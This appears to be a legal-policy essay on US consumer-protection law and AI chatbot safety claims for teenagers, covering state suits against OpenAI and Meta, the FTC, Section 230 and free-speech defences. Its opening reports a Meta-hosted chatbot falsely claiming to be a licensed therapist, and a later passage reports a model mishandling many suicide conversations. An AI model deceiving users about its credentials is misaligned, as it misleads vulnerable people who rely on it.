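In June 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups sent the FTC and state officials a complaint about therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The federation had set up a chatbot on Meta's service and told it that it was not a licensed therapist, but the chatbot claimed to be one anyway. One test doesn't measure how often this happens, but it suggests that the false claims don't come only from users' instructions.

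These complaints do not require the FTC to sue or even to reply publicly. They mainly preserve early evidence and help investigators decide what to request. A developer that reads a detailed, credible complaint about its chatbot will also find it harder to say later that it did not know of the problem.

### Safety statements before a jury: the case against Meta

The most similar case to have reached a verdict is about social media. New Mexico sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in 2023, after state investigators using accounts that appeared to belong to children received sexual content and solicitations. The state accused Meta of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed $375 million in civil penalties.

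The jurors considered public statements about safety by Meta's executives, including its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They found that Meta had made misleading statements and engaged in unconscionable practices, meaning it had taken unfair advantage of young users. New Mexico's law allows a maximum of $5,000 per violation, so the total penalty implies at least 75,000 violations. Even a low maximum per violation can lead to a large penalty if a court counts violations broadly. Meta said it would appeal.

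The verdict shows that a jury can treat reassuring words about a platform as statements of fact and compare them with what the company knew. Lawyers for the states suing OpenAI will probably try to make the same comparison using staff warnings, test results and complaints. But New Mexico's law requires proof that the company knowingly made a false or misleading statement. The jury did not have to decide whether Meta had enough evidence for its claims when it made them, so the verdict did not test the substantiation rule.

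Many of the dangers on Instagram come from other people, such as an adult who contacts a child, but ChatGPT writes its own replies, so a state can connect a harmful message to the product more directly. Proving that the message caused an injury can still be difficult, because people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were often already unwell.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, Levy reports. The settlement ended a separate trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, and Meta promised stronger safety measures for children on Facebook and Instagram. Because the parties settled, the trial produced no ruling that would bind OpenAI. The states did learn that they could obtain both money and product changes by suing under consumer law. After the settlement, Meta urged competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI responded similarly to the October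 suits, saying that any new policies should cover "the entire AI industry".

### How far the cases depend on missing evidence

Florida does not allege the lack of a reasonable basis as a separate violation in any of its ten counts. The advertising claims in the October suits, as the states and reporters have described them, are mainly about falsehood and concealment. The complaint about Replika relies more directly on the lack of evidence for safety claims, but it was filed by advocacy groups, which cannot enforce the reasonable-basis rule themselves.

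| Case | What the plaintiff has to establish about the claim | Would missing tests be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida's deception count against OpenAI | The claims or omissions were likely to mislead reasonable consumers | Possibly, if the court follows the FTC's approach |
| Florida's fraud count | OpenAI made a false statement knowingly, and people relied on it | No |
| Kansas and Iowa against OpenAI | The claims were deceptive under state law | Yes, for claims covered by the reasonable-basis provisions |
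| California against OpenAI | OpenAI misdescribed its control of its tests | No, the question is whether the description was true |
| Kentucky against Character.AI | The assurances to parents and minors were false or misleading | Perhaps not, unless the assurances implied that tests existed |
| The complaint about Replika | The company lacked support for its health claims | Yes, if the FTC brings a case |

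States have practical reasons to emphasise that a company's safety claims were false rather than merely unsupported. Evidence of deaths and cruel messages persuades juries, and proof of serious injury helps to justify penalties, refunds and changes to the product. If a state proves only that the company lacked evidence, the company may offer to reword an advertisement and leave the chatbot as it is.

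If a state argued that a safety claim was false, OpenAI would ask what "safe" means, which version of ChatGPT the witnesses used, and whether similar teenagers who never used it fared any better. The state could avoid most of that dispute by arguing instead that OpenAI lacked evidence for the claim. It could take the statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default", find the date it was posted, and ask for the tests OpenAI had by then.

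OpenAI could produce the comparisons it published in October 2025 of how its models responded to people in distress. It may also have had unpublished tests of its protections for minors. The published comparisons covered users in general, so a state could argue that they did not show what happened to teenagers. The state could also ask how often OpenAI's system mistook a teenager for an adult.

A state could combine these approaches by first challenging the missing evidence and asking the court for an early order against the slogan, while continuing to investigate whether the product caused injuries. If the test records were good, the state could drop that charge and still pursue charges over hidden risks or unfair design. Parents would stop seeing the claim during the longer case if the records were poor.

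## Defences a developer can raise and how far they go

A developer with poor test records will want a court to dismiss the case before it has to disclose them. It might argue that the First Amendment protects its safety claims, or that Section 230, a 1996 federal law that shields online platforms, bars the suit. If those arguments fail, it can cite federal AI policy, the lack of an agreed test, or the fact that no product is perfectly safe.

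### Free speech

American courts protect advertising less than political or scientific speech. Under the Supreme Court's test in Central Hudson (1980), the government can prohibit advertising that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To restrict other advertising, it must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and does not go much further than necessary. The Court reasoned that advertising deserves protection because it informs buyers, which misleading advertising does not do.

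A developer could object that an unsupported claim may still be true, so the government could be banning a true statement. But the claim also implies that the company has evidence for it, which would be false. POM Wonderful's free-speech defence failed for the advertisements it had already run.

Sayyed (2026), a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, argues in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the agency's current approach to AI raises serious First Amendment problems. Yet Sayyed accepts that ordinary deception law applies "without modification" when a company makes an express, falsifiable claim about its AI without substantiation.

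Sayyed cites Chiles v. Salazar, a March 2026 Supreme Court decision about a Colorado law that limited what licensed counsellors could say in talk therapy. The Court treated the law as regulating speech by viewpoint, which requires rigorous scrutiny, but it listed fraud among the traditional exceptions. A state could therefore face a serious constitutional challenge if it dictated what a chatbot may tell a distressed teenager, but its legal position would be much stronger if it challenged the chatbot's advertising instead.

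Developers also argue that designing a model is a form of editing. The Cato Institute describes OpenAI's decision to make ChatGPT less sycophantic as "a subjective editorial decision". According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred all private injury claims over its chatbots' words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to hold that those words were speech. Higher courts may disagree, but protection for a chatbot's replies would not extend to false promises about them, just as a newspaper's freedom to edit its articles doesn't allow it to lie to advertisers about its circulation.

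This defence is stronger when a regulator cannot test the promise without taking sides on the content. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) recounts that in 2004 the FTC declined to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to evaluate the news. A developer could likewise argue that a regulator would have to evaluate its answers on religion or sex to decide whether they are "age-appropriate". But a regulator can count how often an assistant gives a suicidal teenager a method of self-harm, and doing so does not involve it in a political dispute. It should define the harms it is investigating in similarly concrete terms.

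Research papers are much harder to challenge as false advertising. In ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics (2013), the maker of a lung treatment for premature babies sued over a journal article that linked a rival's product to lower death rates. A federal appeals court ruled that scientific conclusions on a disputed question are not false advertising if the authors draw them from genuine data and describe the data and methods accurately. The rival could also promote the article as long as it didn't misrepresent the conclusions. The suit was between competitors, but a developer could use the same reasoning to defend a system card that reports a pass rate and explains the grading. That defence would not cover a slogan that presented the pass rate as proof that the assistant is "safe for teenagers".

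Policy debate has similar protection, except for a company's factual claims about itself. When critics attacked conditions in factories that made Nike's shoes, Nike answered in press releases and letters. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that these could be commercial speech, because Nike made factual statements about its own operations to potential buyers. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and the parties settled. A developer that argues for teenagers' access to AI is therefore probably safe from advertising law. But if the same post describes the developer's own safety tests, advertising law may apply to that description, at least in California.

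### Section 230 and the developer's own words

Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user defames a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the user but not Facebook's owner, Meta. A developer that writes "safe for teenagers" on its own website is making the claim itself, so Section 230 offers it little obvious protection.

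In *Commonwealth vs. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the state accuses Meta of falsely saying that Instagram was safe and not addictive. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, the state's highest court, ruled unanimously that Section 230 did not block the claim, because it concerned Meta's own speech. Volokh (2026) notes in *Massachusetts High Court* that the court did not decide whether Meta broke the law or has a First Amendment defence.

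Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026) strongly criticises the decision, pointing out that other courts have applied Section 230 to false advertising claims that were really about how a service moderated its users' posts. That argument could help an app like NGL, whose users wrote the bullying messages it promised to filter. It would be much weaker for ChatGPT, because other users don't write its replies.

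A developer can argue that Section 230 covers a chatbot's replies because the model only rearranges text that other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* repeats Volokh's answer that people also build sentences from words they have encountered, but are still responsible for defamation. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, has also said that it does not cover chatbots' output.

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects developers of generative AI products. In March 2026 a federal judge in California rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a suit over fraudulent investment advertisements, because Meta's AI had allegedly written some of the text. The same day, the judge accepted the defence in a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative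 AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the first case also failed in June, because federal securities law barred it. In August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described the treatment of newer generative products as an issue courts had yet to decide.

OpenAI has been cautious about using Section 230 as a defence. When a radio host sued over ChatGPT's false story linking him to embezzlement, the company won under ordinary defamation law without invoking it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*. Character.AI might have a better Section 230 argument where a user created the character, but the company's software still wrote the character's replies.

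The March ruling against Meta helps developers in one respect. The plaintiffs had treated Facebook's ban on scam advertisements as a promise that Meta would prevent them, but the judge read it as a rule for users. A developer could likewise argue that its policy against content about self-harm governs how people may use the assistant and does not guarantee what the assistant will say. It could not make that argument about a page telling parents that alerts "keep teens safe".

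### What federal AI policy changes

A developer might argue that an enforcement case conflicts with the Trump administration's policy of promoting AI. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the FTC to review its investigations and past orders for any that "unduly burden AI innovation". Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes what followed as a "dual approach", in which the agency pulled back from cases about what AI products can do but continued to pursue false claims about them.

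The best-known example of the first part is the Rytr case. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could produce product reviews, and a 2024 FTC order banned it from offering that service because customers might post fake ones. The FTC cancelled the ban in December 2025 in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*. It found that the original complaint had not alleged that anyone published a false review or that Rytr knew of any such use. The commissioners wrote that the same logic would let the agency punish companies that make pencils.

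The FTC had never accused Rytr of exaggerating what its product could do, and in the same order it promised to keep pursuing companies that "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". The decision therefore does little to help a developer defend an unsupported safety claim. It is more useful against a charge of unfair design, because the FTC faulted the complaint for failing to show likely injury or weigh harm against benefits. The FTC may now find it easier to challenge a chatbot's advertising than its design.

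President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 targeted state AI laws, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The order directed the FTC to explain how federal deception law applies to state rules that require changes to AI's "truthful outputs". It also called for a proposed federal law that would override some state AI rules, but not child-safety protections. Florida, Kansas and Iowa are suing OpenAI under consumer laws that are not specific to AI.

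On 1 July 2026, the FTC issued its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The agency argues that AI companies have led people to expect the most accurate answers their systems can give, so a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as correcting "historical injustices", may deceive its users. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) explains that the proposal does not cover ordinary mistakes caused by a model's technical limits, and that companies can avoid liability by clearly disclosing their other goals.

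The proposal leaves the substantiation rule in place, which Sayyed welcomes, but Sayyed disputes how broadly the FTC interprets marketing. The FTC relies partly on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which Sayyed considers puffery, and offers no surveys showing what buyers took them to mean. If courts accepted the FTC's interpretation, developers would find it much harder to dismiss a word like "safe" as vague praise.

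The proposal could also create a problem for teen products. Suppose a sixteen-year-old asks for a 600-calorie diet and the teen version declines. The refusal protects the teenager but also steers the answer away from what the user wanted. The FTC would exempt refusals to produce legally unprotected content, but most diet advice is lawful. A developer might say it cannot protect teenagers and also follow federal policy, but it can do both by telling users that the teen version won't give them extreme diets.

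Other critics want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026), a digital rights group writing with two other organisations, objects that the agency would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that correcting a bias makes a system less accurate. These objections concern control over model outputs and would carry little weight in a case about missing evidence for a safety claim.

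The FTC also argues that federal law overrides Colorado's AI law where the two conflict. Sayyed answers that a company can obey both laws by following Colorado's and disclosing that it does so, and that a nonbinding statement cannot override a state law anyway. As of early December, the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version of its statement.

In late September Ferguson stressed that existing law applies to AI. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, adds that the FTC could enforce the safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House that week. On this view, a developer that publicly promised to test its products could be liable for breaking the promise. Federal policy may affect which cases the FTC brings, but so far it has not removed the need for evidence.

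### When experts have not agreed on a test

Due process requires fair notice of what the law prohibits, and a developer can fairly complain that no authority has told it how to test a chatbot for teenagers. It might spend a year on careful tests, and the FTC could then hire a psychiatrist who would have preferred different ones.

The FTC has faced a similar problem with environmental claims. ECM BioFilms sold an additive that it said made plastic "biodegradable", although no law specified how quickly biodegradable plastic had to break down. The agency used consumer surveys to find that a significant minority of people expected the plastic to break down within five years, and ECM could not show that it would. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's decision in 2017. ECM had to support the claim as its customers understood it, even though the term had no agreed definition.

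The agency's guides on environmental marketing also advise companies to name a specific benefit rather than simply call a product "eco-friendly", because companies are very unlikely to be able to support everything buyers might take that term to mean. The claim that an AI assistant is "safe for teenagers" has the same weakness.

Banning every safety claim until experts agree on one test would be a mistake, though, because agreement could take years and the ban would silence companies with good evidence. A developer that asked independent clinicians to design its tests, recorded its reasons beforehand and tested the finished product would have a good defence, even if other experts preferred another method. If it lost, it could reasonably ask for a narrow order. The FTC could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guides to AI safety claims with worked examples, as it has for environmental claims.

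### How the law reads "safe" for other goods

Developers are right that "safe" rarely means free of all risk. In a 1980 case about workplace benzene, the Supreme Court's lead opinion pointed out that few people consider driving a car unsafe, though it carries some risk. Regulators have defined the word in several ways.

| Product or setting | What "safe" means in law |
|---|---|
| Food additives in the United States | Competent scientists are reasonably certain that the substance is not harmful when used as intended |
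| American workplaces with toxic chemicals | Workers face no significant risk, though they may face some risk |
| Consumer products in the European Union | The product poses no risk, or only the minimum acceptable risk that comes with its use, including foreseeable use by children |
| Pesticides in the United States | Labels may not call the product "safe", even with the words "when used as directed" |

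The first three definitions allow some risk, so a developer can use them to argue that one bad reply does not disprove its claim, but it still has to show how often bad replies occur. The definitions also govern products more than advertising, so a court would still have to consider what parents understood the claim to mean, as the court did for buyers of Firestone's "Safe Tire".

The pesticide rule is the most relevant to a claim about suicidal teenagers. It prevents a reassuring label from making people careless with a dangerous product, and "safe in a crisis" could reassure parents in the same way. A regulator could reasonably bar that claim for all chatbots for now, but banning the word "safe" for every use would be harder to justify.

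### Whether liability will silence developers

Anthropic voluntarily published a result showing that one of its models, without claude.ai's instructions, responded appropriately in only 60% of long conversations about suicide. A lawyer suing the company could show that figure to a jury, while a rival that never ran the test would have no such figure to use against it. If companies that disclose poor results are sued more often than those that don't, developers may run fewer tests or stop publishing the results.

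Research on company finances gives this objection some support. In 1995 Congress gave American companies more protection from lawsuits over forecasts that turned out to be wrong. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001) found that high-technology companies then published more forecasts. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009) found that companies sued over their disclosures told investors less afterwards. But safety tests differ from profit forecasts because they report something that has already happened.

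Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) reported that new legal claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters after the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation. The study had no comparison hospitals, and claims may have been falling across Michigan anyway, so the policy may not have caused the whole drop.

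Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose more. In 2004 New York's attorney general accused the drug company GlaxoSmithKline of hiding unfavourable studies of its antidepressant Paxil in children and teenagers. The company paid $2.5 million and agreed to publish summaries of its clinical trials.

The legal effect of publishing a poor safety score depends largely on what the law punishes. A developer that publishes the score and makes no safety claim does not violate the substantiation rule, and publishing helps it answer a charge that it hid the risk. But families could still use the score in a negligence suit to show that the company knew of a danger, so developers have some reason to worry.

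One answer is to limit the use of developers' published results as evidence against them in private lawsuits, provided they publish their full results and methods, including failed runs. Congress passed a similar law before 2000, when many people feared that older computers would misread the date. It limited the use of companies' published statements about their readiness as evidence against them in private lawsuits, but not in regulators' enforcement actions. Developers could lose the protection if they hid results or quoted them selectively in advertising. However, the protection could deprive an injured family of useful evidence.

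Another answer is to make reporting compulsory, so that a developer cannot benefit from withholding results. A 2007 American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to publish their results. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) found that sponsors had met the one-year deadline for only 41% of the trials whose results were due, and had reported results at all for 64%. A reporting rule for AI developers would therefore need deadlines, penalties and an agency willing to enforce them. It would also need to specify the tests, or a company could comply by publishing results only from easy ones.

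### The burden on small developers

Evidence costs a small developer a far larger share of its income than it costs a large one. Suppose clinicians charge $150 an hour and take ten minutes to read each test conversation. Reading 1,000 conversations would cost $25,000, and reading 30,000 would cost $750,000. Either bill would be tiny relative to OpenAI's income. A three-person company with a homework helper might be able to pay the first, but the second could bankrupt it. Large developers might welcome strict testing rules that keep such rivals out. Ferguson has warned against listening only to established companies about how the government should regulate them.

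Some of the cost of testing can be shared. Researchers can release their scenarios and scoring rules for anyone to use, and a company that supplies a model can give its customers detailed test results. A small company would still have to test its own product, but it could build on this work. A regulator can also accept a less precise result for a modest claim because of the cost.

The cost of testing is a much weaker reason to accept thin evidence for the claim that an assistant is "safe in a crisis", because a dangerous reply from a small company's assistant can hurt a teenager as badly as one from a large company's. A small company can still make narrower claims that are cheap to test.
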